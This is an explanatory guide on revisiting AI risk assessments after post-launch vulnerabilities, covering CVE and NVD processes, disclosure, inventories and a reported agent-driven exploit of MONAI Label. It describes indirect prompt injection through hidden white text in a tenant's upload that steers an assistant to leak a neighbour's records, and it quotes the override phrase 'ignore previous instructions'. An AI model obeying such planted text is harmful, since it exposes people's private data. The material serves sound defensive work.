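# Reassessing the Risk of an AI System When a Security Vulnerability Is Found After Deployment

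## Why a vulnerability found after launch can undo a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Organisations usually write one before deploying an AI system, and someone with authority uses it to decide whether the system may go live. Months or years later, a security researcher, customer or software supplier may find a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm or break a security or safety rule. If the assessors assumed that no such weakness existed, the approval was based on a mistake. This can happen with any software, but some weaknesses in AI systems cannot be completely repaired, so the organisation cannot simply fix the fault and carry on under the old approval.

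The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. The framework is now under revision. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, similarly combines the probability of harm with its severity. A vulnerability found after launch can change either the probability or the severity, and often changes both.

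### One request through a simple assistant

Caseworkers at a hypothetical city housing office use an assistant to search the office's documents. A software company built the assistant around a language model rented from an AI developer. The assistant has three groups of components, and each question passes through all of them.

Tenants upload letters, photographs and medical notes. Before a caseworker asks anything, the data pipeline turns each file into plain text, cuts the text into passages and stores them in a search index with the office's policy manuals. When a caseworker types "What has the tenant at 14 Mill Lane reported about damp?", the search software picks out the passages that match best. A small program then combines the company's standing instructions, the question and those passages into one text, the prompt.

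The prompt goes to the model, a very large file of numbers plus the software that runs it. The model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Integrations are connections that let the model read from or act on other systems. In this case, the model's output contains a request to open the tenant's record in the case-management system and another to draft an email to the repairs contractor. Ordinary software carries out both requests through an account with its own permissions. The caseworker gets an answer with the draft attached but doesn't see these steps.

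### Vulnerability, incident, hazard and flaw

Suppose the index does not carry over the access rights of the original files, so a caseworker who asks the right question can read about a colleague's tenants. That is a vulnerability even if no caseworker has ever tried it. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers security procedures and internal controls as well as code, so a rule that lets a junior employee approve new integrations alone could also count.

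An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of the rules has occurred, such as when a caseworker uses the gap to read a former partner's file. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction, treating incidents as actual harms and hazards as potential dangers. A hazard can exist without an attacker. For example, if the index still holds a gas-safety manual that the office withdrew two years ago, the assistant may quote it to somebody with a faulty boiler.

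*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI problems, defines hazard and vulnerability identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers use the first term and security specialists use the second. The paper's broadest term, flaw, covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malice and whether or not harm has occurred yet. For example, an assistant that drafts sneering letters to tenants has a flaw, even though an attacker gains nothing from it.

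Definitions of "incident" also vary, which matters to anyone who has to report one. NIST's risk management guide for US federal information systems (SP 800-37, Revision 2) reproduces a statutory definition that includes events which "imminently" jeopardise a system or its information. Under that definition, probing the housing office's index might count as an incident even before anyone reads any files. A "serious incident" under the AI Act requires a result, such as a death, serious harm to property or the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

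### Claims and the assumptions beneath them

Each claim in a risk assessment holds only if certain other statements are true. Safety engineers write out this structure in an assurance case, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in its intended setting. Most assessments of office software are less formal, but their claims also depend on assumptions, and NIST asks organisations to write down their assumptions about a system's purposes, uses and risks.

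The housing office's assessment might contain the claim that nobody can use the assistant to read a tenant's file that they have no right to see. Beneath it lie three assumptions:

- The search index keeps the access rights of every file it copies.
- Text inside an uploaded file cannot make the model open other people's records.
- The model opens records with the permissions of the caseworker who asked, and no others.

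Now a tenant uploads a letter containing a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction for the assistant to open a neighbour's record and copy the medical details into its reply. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the system but writes something that the system later processes as an instruction. If the assistant follows the instruction and the caseworker sends the reply without noticing, the assumption about uploaded files is false and the claim that depends on it no longer holds.

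The assumption about permissions may still be true. It wasn't enough to support the claim by itself, but if it holds, it limits the loss to the sixty or so households on one caseworker's list instead of every household in the city. To find out how much of the assessment is wrong, somebody therefore has to trace which claims depended on the false assumption, and which of the remaining assumptions now matter more than anyone planned.

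In assurance-case terms, the hidden-text finding is a defeater, which is anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. Teams miss defeaters before launch because the search for them, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, is laborious, depends on the analysts' judgement and creativity, and is prone to confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording a defeater, with spaces for the affected claim, the underlying assumptions, the severity, the stage at which the problem emerges and the remaining risk.

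*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable AI models, gives the team two options. The team can refute the defeater, or it can sustain it and must then modify the argument or the system. Neither option lets the team leave both unchanged on the ground that nothing bad has happened yet. The safety case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

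### The risk was there all along

When a researcher reports the hidden-text attack, the housing office learns that the likelihood in its risk assessment was already wrong when the responsible official signed it, because the software had the same vulnerability then.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, notes that they can arise at any point from design to deployment, so one found after launch may be much older. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a risk can also lie dormant at one stage of an AI system's life and grow later as the system changes. Risk can grow without any change to the system too, for example when someone publishes an easy way to exploit an old weakness. The office then has to correct its original underestimate and account for the increase since.

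The exposure window is the time between a vulnerable component going into use and the flaw being fixed. Say the office launched the assistant on 3 March, switched on tenant uploads, the vulnerable component, on 1 June, heard about the flaw from the researcher on 20 September and fixed it on 27 September. The window is 118 days, and the office knew about the flaw for only the last seven. It has to ask whether anyone else found the flaw in the 111 days before the researcher reported it.

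Logs are the main way to find out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. If the housing office keeps logs for only thirty days, then on 20 September it has no record of the first 81 days of the window, and it cannot rule out an incident even though it knows of none.

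Earlier decisions that relied on the assessment also need checking. If a neighbouring city relied on the housing office's assessment to approve the same assistant, it too made its decision without accounting for the vulnerability.

### Patching and reassessment

Patching fixes the vulnerability, while reassessment means redoing some or all of the risk assessment with the new information and asking whether the decision to deploy is still justified.

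A patch is enough when it makes the broken assumption true. Suppose the assistant's search tool pastes the caseworker's words straight into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. Anyone who types a fragment of SQL into the search box could then read or alter the whole database, an attack called SQL injection. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the typed words separate from the command so that the database engine can never interpret them as an instruction. Once the software company has rewritten and tested the query, and a check of the logs for the whole exposure window has found no sign of an attack, the assumption behind the claim holds. The office records the episode and keeps the approval in place.

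David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection, such as hidden text in an upload, as thoroughly as SQL injection. David C argues that the resemblance between the two is dangerous. In both, the system treats data as an instruction, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give its instructions priority, marking off untrusted passages or running detectors over the input. Filtering for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" is weaker, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

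The office therefore cannot rely on a patch to restore the assumption about uploaded files. It has to drop the assumption and see whether the claim can rest on something else. One candidate is a rule, which David C quotes with approval, that a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's material. Under this rule, an assistant reading a tenant's letter could open only what the tenant could open. That might rescue the claim, but it would make the assistant less useful. If the office cannot accept the remaining risk, David C's conclusion is that the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

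After a supplier fixes a vulnerability, its customers still have to judge whether the system is suitable for them. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian fixed a flaw through which one crafted link could make its Rovo assistant leak company data. Each company still has to decide whether to use an assistant with that much access.

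Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards. NIST expects organisations to show that it does not exceed the tolerance they set themselves. If the risk is unacceptable, NIST says deployment should cease safely until they can manage it. A named person has to accept or refuse the residual risk. In US federal agencies, under NIST's guide for information systems, this is the authorizing official, whose written approval can list events that trigger its review. If the official finds the risk unacceptable and no immediate step can reduce it, the agency halts the system if it is already running. A vulnerability found after launch can mean that the official approved the system on a false description of it. The housing office's official accepted the residual risk of a system in which uploaded files could not steer the model, but they could steer it from the start.

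### How a late finding differs from an update or from drift

Organisations also reassess AI systems when they plan updates or monitor for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the data used to build the system becomes outdated. These reassessments differ from one prompted by a vulnerability mainly in how far back someone has to look.

| Event | What changes | When the assumption fails | How far back to check |
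|---|---|---|---|
| Planned update | The system, on a known date | On that date, if at all | To the update |
| Drift | The world or the data around the system | Gradually, from a date someone must estimate | To the start of the decline |
| Vulnerability found late | Knowledge of the system | Usually before or at launch, or when a faulty component arrives | Across the whole exposure window |

Many rules cover only the kinds of event in the top two rows. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes separate triggers for these events: a change in capability leads to a new evaluation, drift leads to a documentation update, and a change of component leads to a disclosure about the deployed system. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Discovering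 an old weakness does not change the system, so it falls outside this definition, although the repair might meet it. The Act's post-market monitoring fits a late finding better, since it involves the provider reviewing experience from use to identify any need for corrective action.

The usual checks for drift will not catch a vulnerability, because an assistant can answer every ordinary question correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter it reads.

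When a supplier changes a model without announcing it, a deployer may be unable to tell whether a weakness was present at launch or introduced later. A weakness found in September may have arrived with an update in July. *Silent Updates* found that current disclosure practices provide no reliable record connecting published evaluations to deployed systems. A deployer who cannot date the change should probably count the period of exposure from launch.

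### Who does what

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses it under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is the provider of the housing assistant, and the office is its deployer. If the office had built the assistant itself, it would be both. The AI developer that rents out the model and whoever wrote the file converter are component suppliers.

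The outside researcher, component supplier, provider and deployer each see a different part of the problem. The researcher can show that an attack works but doesn't have the logs or the risk assessment, and may not know where to send the report, as Longpre and colleagues found in a survey of reporting systems. The supplier can repair its own component but often doesn't know what its customers have connected to it. The provider has to work out which of its claims relied on that component, ship a fix and warn deployers. The deployer knows whose records are at risk and can switch off an integration the same day.

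The decision about continued use stays with the deployer. Under NIST's guide, a federal agency may rely on a provider's existing approval package after considering its age and any difference in setting, but the agency remains responsible and accountable for the risks to its own operations and to individuals. The agency is also supposed to make sure that the provider shares its monitoring information and reports significant changes and events that compromise the agency's data. A weakness present since launch that nobody is known to have exploited is neither a change nor a compromise, so a deployer that wants to hear about one would do well to require such notice in the contract.

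## Learning of a vulnerability and checking whether the system is affected

The housing office learned of the hidden-text attack because a researcher wrote to it. Most news of vulnerabilities comes from notices published by suppliers and public agencies. No single channel covers the whole system, so someone has to read notices from several and work out whether they concern the assistant.

| Channel | What it catches | What it misses |
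|---|---|---|
| Supplier advisories | Flaws that a supplier has confirmed in its own product | Flaws the supplier disputes, hasn't found or fixes quietly |
| CVE list | Publicly disclosed security flaws in named products | Software made for one customer, and most unwanted model behaviour |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | CVE entries, some with product lists and severity scores added | Added details for entries outside three priority groups |
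| CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers have already used | Flaws whose use nobody has noticed, or that have no CVE number |
| Bug bounties | Flaws the company has offered to pay for | Most jailbreaks and false answers |
| Outside researchers | New attacks, including attacks on model behaviour | Systems that researchers cannot reach |
| Internal testing | Faults in the deployer's own data, settings and permissions | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
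| Monitoring | Attempts against the live system | Flaws nobody has tried, and attacks that look like ordinary use |

### Advisories and CVE numbers

Suppliers publish advisories that describe flaws in their own products and usually name the versions that fix them. Most advisories quote a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-3303. These numbers come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them suppliers, assign the numbers.

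The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require these organisations to publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing a number. Suppliers among them must also post their advisories publicly, with no login required. But the programme is voluntary, and the small company that built the housing assistant may not belong to it. The rules also advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the company wrote the assistant for this office alone, a flaw in its own code will probably never appear on the list, although a flaw in a public software package the assistant uses might.

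The CVE list is now too long for anyone to read through. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer for 2026 and 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

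Publication times on the list can also be wrong. A large batch of errors came from a system that MITRE, the programme's non-profit secretariat, plans to retire in 2027, as Gooding (2026) reports in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*. A deployer that may later have to show when it learned of a flaw should keep its own log of when each notice arrived.

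### Why most flaws in model behaviour get no number

The CVE rules define a vulnerability by its effect on security, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system unavailable. An assistant that drafts sneering letters to tenants has no such effect, so this behaviour gets no CVE number. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often faces a different obstacle, because the rules advise against treating the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. Most defences against hostile prompts arguably fit that description.

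A CVE record must also name an affected product and should name the fixed version. But language models in general tend to follow instructions hidden in a document, and no version has removed this tendency. NVIDIA states its position in the title of *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. The CVE Program's own AI working group holds a similar view, and told the board that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Opinion was less settled at the start of that year, when a survey on the subject produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

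A prompt injection flaw can get a CVE number when it breaks a security boundary in a particular product. The CVE rules forbid refusing a number solely because the technology is AI. CVE-2024-3303, for example, covers a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing program code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record, which Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL reproduces, lists the affected versions. The hidden-text attack on the housing assistant exposes a neighbour's records in much the same way, so it would probably qualify if the assistant were a public product.

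A deployer that watches only the CVE list may learn of a flaw in an application like GitLab's but miss a new jailbreak of the model its own assistant runs on.

### What NIST changed in April 2026

The NVD is NIST's version of the CVE list. NIST analysts add details such as severity scores and affected products. Many vulnerability scanners, which compare installed software with lists of known flaws, rely on these details.

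NIST used to aim to add details to every entry, which it calls enrichment. It gave up that aim on 15 April 2026, as NIST (2026) announced, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. They now give priority to three groups, which Security Magazine lists:

- flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
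- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in critical software, as an executive order defines it.

Everything else still appears in the database, but with the label "lowest priority" and no date for enrichment. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the submitting organisation has supplied one. It moved the backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

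Suppose the package that converts tenants' uploads into text has a flaw outside the three groups. The NVD has an entry for the flaw but may not list the affected products. If the list is missing, a scanner that checks only that list finds no match, and the office gets a report showing no flaw in a vulnerable system. A specialist quoted in Security Magazine expects a significant effect on tools hard-coded to base their results on NVD data. The backlog makes this worse for systems already in use, because a flaw may have had a CVE number since before launch but lacked the details a scanner needs to find it.

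A scanner can also read suppliers' advisories and the original CVE records, which must name at least one affected product, but the names often don't match those in a customer's inventory. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat blamed inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers for false alarms and manual work. Scanners can miss many CVEs even for well-known AI products. The security company Expel was tracking 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude and found that scanning technology covered 44% of them. The office should ask its scanner's maker which sources the product uses, and treat a clean result as "no match found". The office can also email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry.

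NIST still aims to enrich a vulnerability's entry within one business day of CISA adding it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If the catalogue lists a component of the assistant, the office should immediately search its logs from the exposure window. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, because CISA can't list a flaw until somebody notices an attack.

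These arrangements may change again. In August, NIST asked for public suggestions on modernising the database, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026).

### Bug bounties and outside researchers

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Other companies publish a disclosure policy without a reward, which tells researchers where to send reports and what the company wants to hear about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for bounties and disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that covered AI usually accepted reports of prompt injection (71%) but seldom accepted jailbreaking (27%) or hallucination, meaning false answers (17%). The largest group, 44% of the companies,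 had a channel that didn't mention AI reports. These were mainly firms that build applications on generative AI, as the housing office's supplier does.

Most researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the supplier privately, agree to keep the flaw secret while it prepares a fix, and publish once the fix is ready. The deployer often learns of the flaw only on publication day. This delay lengthens the deployer's exposure window, but it means a fix exists by the time attackers learn of the flaw.

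Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is available makes less sense when no complete fix is coming. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, records a discussion of how "unpatchability" affects this process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that people who disclose such flaws inform users and security managers as well as vendors, and put mitigations ahead of patches. The housing office could have switched off tenant uploads on the day the researcher found the hidden-text attack, long before the software company had an update ready.

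### FLARE-AI and the problems with reporting

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Three AI developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) run four of them, and three more belong to CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The other five are three public databases, a Mozilla bounty programme and an OECD reporting framework. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, academics and coordinators. Some of the security researchers among them tested early versions of a new form on flaws they had already found.

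The study identified five problems:

- Researchers struggle to find the right form and to learn what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure.
- Each system accepts different kinds of problem and sorts them into its own categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its reward programme covers only three.
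- The forms ask for very different amounts of information. Required fields range from four on an OpenAI form to between 18 and 20 on CISA's, and total fields from seven to 53. Most ask only for the model's name, although developers also need its version, the user's location and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product.
- Reports rarely travel. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same weakness, so a researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in form after form.
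- Few systems tell people what to do when the evidence itself is illegal to possess, as with child sexual abuse material that a model has generated.

The proposed form, FLARE-AI, is meant to suit both reporters, who wanted something short, and recipients, who wanted detail. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the answers determine which questions come next. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, in a format their software can read.

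Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Submitting the form also doesn't fulfill any legal duty to report. The form isn't sent to deployers, so the housing office would still depend on the software company or a public database to learn of a vulnerability.

### What the deployer has to find for itself

CSET points out that machine-learning systems are often tailored to each user, so a vulnerability may affect only one customer. In the housing office, the search index loses the access rights of the original files because of how somebody set up this particular assistant, so no supplier will publish an advisory about the fault. A tester could find it in an afternoon by logging in as a junior caseworker and asking about a colleague's tenants.

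Monitoring can reveal a flaw through its effects. For example, if an assistant opens eleven tenants' records to answer one question about damp, the incident is worth investigating even if nobody knows the cause.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their own AI systems. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper felt that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, which discourages disclosure. When an office reports that it knows of no vulnerabilities, the official reading the report should ask who has been looking for them.

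### The component inventory

Each notice names a component, so the office needs a list of its system's components to check it against. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages in a product and their versions, including packages that other packages depend on. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and similar parts. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two common formats, have fields for both. The provider can generate much of this automatically, but the deployer has to add its own connections, permissions and settings.

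| Item | What to record | Example of news to match against it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and search indexes | Source, date of copying, who can add to them | A publisher withdraws a dataset after finding altered records |
| Models | Supplier and exact version; for a downloaded file, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) | A researcher publishes an attack on that version |
| Prompts | Full text of each version of the standing instructions | The provider finds that one version led the model to reveal private data |
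| Software packages | Name, version and source | A CVE record names the file converter |
| Connected tools | The account used and what it may read or change | An advisory covers the case-management system |

For software packages, Olandt recommends package URLs, which are standard strings that give a package's source and name and can include its version. They avoid mismatches when one supplier calls a package "FileConvert" and another calls it "file-convert-lib".

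Every item also needs the dates it came into use and went out of use. An inventory of current components can show whether the assistant is vulnerable now, but the risk assessment may have been wrong about a version that the office replaced in August.

### Checking one notice

Suppose an advisory reports that versions 2.0 to 2.4 of the file converter let an attacker run commands on the server using a specially made TIFF image. Checking whether the system is affected takes four steps.

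1. Look up the component. The office searches its inventory for the converter and asks the software company whether any other part of the assistant contains a copy. If the inventory is incomplete, finding nothing there settles nothing.
2. Confirm the version on the running system. The inventory gives 2.5, but a second server, which processes large files overnight, still runs 2.3. The office also looks up every version it has used since launch.
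3. Find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw in this configuration. The upload page accepts only PDF, Word and JPEG files, which seems to rule out TIFF images. But the page checks the file's name while the converter checks its contents, so a TIFF renamed "damp.jpg" gets through. A trial on a copy of the system confirms it.
4. Record the answer, the evidence, the date and the name of the person who decided. "Affected since 1 June through tenant uploads" is an answer that the risk assessors can use. If the office is still investigating, the record should say so and set a date for the result.

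Some people doubt that the third step is worth the effort. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. Where a safe update is available, the office should install it without waiting to settle that question. It still needs to find out afterwards whether anyone could have reached the flaw, because that determines whether the approval rested on a false assumption and whether to search the logs.

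A finding that nobody can reach the flaw holds only for the configuration the office checked. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the same forum that a weakness can matter more in combination with others. For example, a second flaw might let an attacker skip the upload page. The record should therefore name the setting that blocks the attack, so that anyone who later changes that setting knows to repeat the check.

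A deployer with an unusual set-up should be especially careful, because it may get no notice of a flaw that affects its system. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in other people's software. They should not do so if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance.

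Flaws in model behaviour need a different test from flaws in software packages. A version number can show that a package contains faulty code, but CSET observes that people checking machine-learning systems are more likely to need a working attack to establish whether a flaw is present. Because a model's output varies, the office has to try the attack many times. Even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the attack's success rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95% confidence.

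### "Not affected" statements

Suppliers can save their customers some of this work by issuing statements in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. For a given flaw, the supplier states that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. A "not affected" statement should include a reason, for example that the product leaves out the vulnerable code or that an attacker cannot control the input that reaches that code. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, due to run from April to July, in which suppliers added this kind of information about their own products directly to CVE records.

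When a supplier says a vulnerability does not affect its product, the reason matters more to a deployer than the conclusion, because some reasons depend on how the product is used. If the product does not contain the vulnerable code, that holds for every customer on that version. But a claim that an attacker cannot control the input may be true of the product as shipped and false in the housing office, where tenants can upload files. The office should also ask which earlier versions the statement covers, since the supplier may be describing only the current one.

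### Hosted models and fixes without notice

The office can inspect a package on its own server, but not the model, which runs on the AI developer's machines. Longpre and colleagues note that customers of hosted services often cannot see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the supplier has fixed it. If a caseworker sees the assistant reveal something it shouldn't, the office should save the prompt, output, time and any model identifier the same day.

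Some suppliers do publish flaws that they have fixed in hosted services. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) mention that Google had followed Microsoft in issuing "No Action CVEs" for cloud vulnerabilities, which leave customers with nothing to install. The programme's rules support the practice, since numbering organisations should disclose any flaw that "requires action or risk assessment" by others. A flaw that made a customer's assumption false seems to meet that test even after the supplier has fixed it. But this is a recommendation and the supplier decides how to apply it, so the office needs the duty in its contract. Useful terms would require the supplier to:

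- report any flaw that could have exposed the office's data or defeated a safeguard the supplier had described, even if it has fixed the flaw and knows of no misuse;
- do so within a fixed period after confirming the flaw, such as five working days, and sooner if attackers are using it;
- give the dates on which the flaw appeared and was closed, so that the office can work out its exposure window;
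- keep the relevant logs and provide them on request;
- announce model changes in advance and let the office stay on a named version for a set period;
- obtain the same commitments from its own suppliers.

The last term matters because the office's contract is with the software company, but the AI developer controls the model. If a supplier worries that early notice will help attackers, it can send a short warning first and withhold the technical details until it has protected all its customers.

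A single city office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, although several cities buying together might have it. If the supplier refuses, the assessment should state that the office may never hear about flaws in the model, and the office should therefore limit what the assistant can open.

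## What flaws in data pipelines, models and integrations change

Once the housing office confirms that a flaw affects its assistant, it has to work out which parts of its risk assessment were wrong, and that depends on where the flaw was. A flaw in the data pipeline may leave altered data behind after the supplier has fixed the software. A weakness in the model's learned behaviour may have no complete fix. If the flaw is in an integration, the supplier can often fix it on its own servers, but the customer still has to reconsider what the model should be able to read.

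### The attack on MONAI Label

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. A radiologist opens a scan in a viewing program, an AI model on the server generates a draft outline of an organ or tumour, and the radiologist corrects it. The team can then train its next model on the corrected outlines, called labels.

In September 2026, attackers used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging server at a university in East Asia and take over the machine. Amazon's threat intelligence team reported the attack on 20 November, and *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes the report's main findings. Amazon's analysts found the attackers' control server on 10 September because somebody had left it open to the internet. It held the prompts and output of a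 campaign that began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours.

The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing an organisation's defences. A human operator gave them a list of university addresses and the goal "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine). The agents chose most of the steps themselves.

Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database without getting in. Against another server, they tried more than 30,000 login combinations, using about 80 real usernames they had compiled from faculty directories, lab websites and academic papers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). They succeeded against the medical-imaging server. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that about 11 minutes passed between mapping the application and writing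 files on the server. The agents gained full control in a later session by planting a file that ran automatically once they had started a training job.

Amazon did not name the software. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, infers that it was MONAI Label, because the project's maintainers credited Amazon's disclosure account in their advisory. The CVE entry for the MONAI Label flaw also dates the first attacks to September.

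The flaw was a simple path traversal. When someone uploaded a scan, the server used a name supplied by the uploader to decide where to save the file, without checking that the location was inside the storage folder. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) notes that the server came with its login switched off, so anyone who could reach it over the network could exploit the flaw. Switching the login on helped only partly, because an ordinary annotator's account was still enough, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026).

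| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The campaign begins | 0 |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' control server | 2 |
| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code | 41 |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish an advisory | 71 |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report | 73 |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which includes the fix | 75 |
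| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | 76 |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 closes two more critical holes | 78 |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to act | 79 |

A hospital that relied on CISA's catalogue would have learned of the flaw 76 days after the campaign began. For 34 of those days, from 19 October to 22 November, the fix was in the public source code but not in any release, so anyone who read the change could have worked out the flaw in every installed copy.

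A system's exposure window starts when the flawed version is installed, so it can be much longer than the 76 days. Version 0.8.5, from 2024, had the flaw, as did earlier versions. A laboratory that installed it on 1 January 2025 and upgraded on 22 November 2026 was exposed for 690 days. Amazon's evidence concerns one attacker, whose methods came to light because of an unprotected control server. It doesn't rule out that someone else found the flaw earlier.

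Reed points out that CISA's assessment in the CVE record listed exploitation as "none", although CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A security team that prioritised by that field alone would have addressed the flaw late.

### Which assumptions failed and what the patch restored

A laboratory's risk assessment might have relied on three assumptions about this server:

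- Uploaded files stay in the storage folder.
- Only trusted people can reach the server.
- Staff will notice an attack in time to stop it.

The first assumption was false in every affected version. Version 0.8.6 fixed the upload fault and a similar one in how the server unpacked archives. A laboratory that installed 0.8.6 and closed the case would still have had two critical vulnerabilities, which version 0.8.8 fixed three days later. When a researcher finds one serious flaw in a component, other people start examining the same code, so it makes sense to check for further releases before recording that the assumption holds again.

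The second assumption depends on the laboratory's network, so no software update can establish it. The project's documentation warns that the server is not meant to face the internet. But research groups often start it themselves on a workstation or a rented cloud machine, as Suriq notes. This can leave it outside the central IT department's routine updates, and the department may not even know the server exists. An assessor should therefore test whether the server answers from outside the network, and find out when the firewall rules last changed.

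The 11 minutes cast doubt on the third assumption. Many assessments rate serious harm as less likely because the system raises alerts and a person reads them. If that person typically takes an hour to read an alert, an attacker who needs 11 minutes will already have finished. Amazon also warned in its report that agents this fast can outrun many security teams. The agents still needed a later session to gain full control, so a prompt response could have limited the damage. An assessment can give credit for alerts that automatically cut off a server, but should give much less for alerts that wait for a person.

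### Why labels and trained models are also in doubt

The published accounts of the attack report no tampering with scans, labels or trained models. The operator's stated goal was access to the machine, and the agents later used a connection into a second university's network to look for other targets. Nothing suggests that the attackers were interested in medical research.

A laboratory with an affected server still can't assume that its data is intact. An attacker with full control of the server could alter anything on it, including the logs. Even someone who used only the upload flaw could overwrite files wherever the server's account had permission to write. Suriq adds that the function for uploading labels had the same fault as the one for uploading scans.

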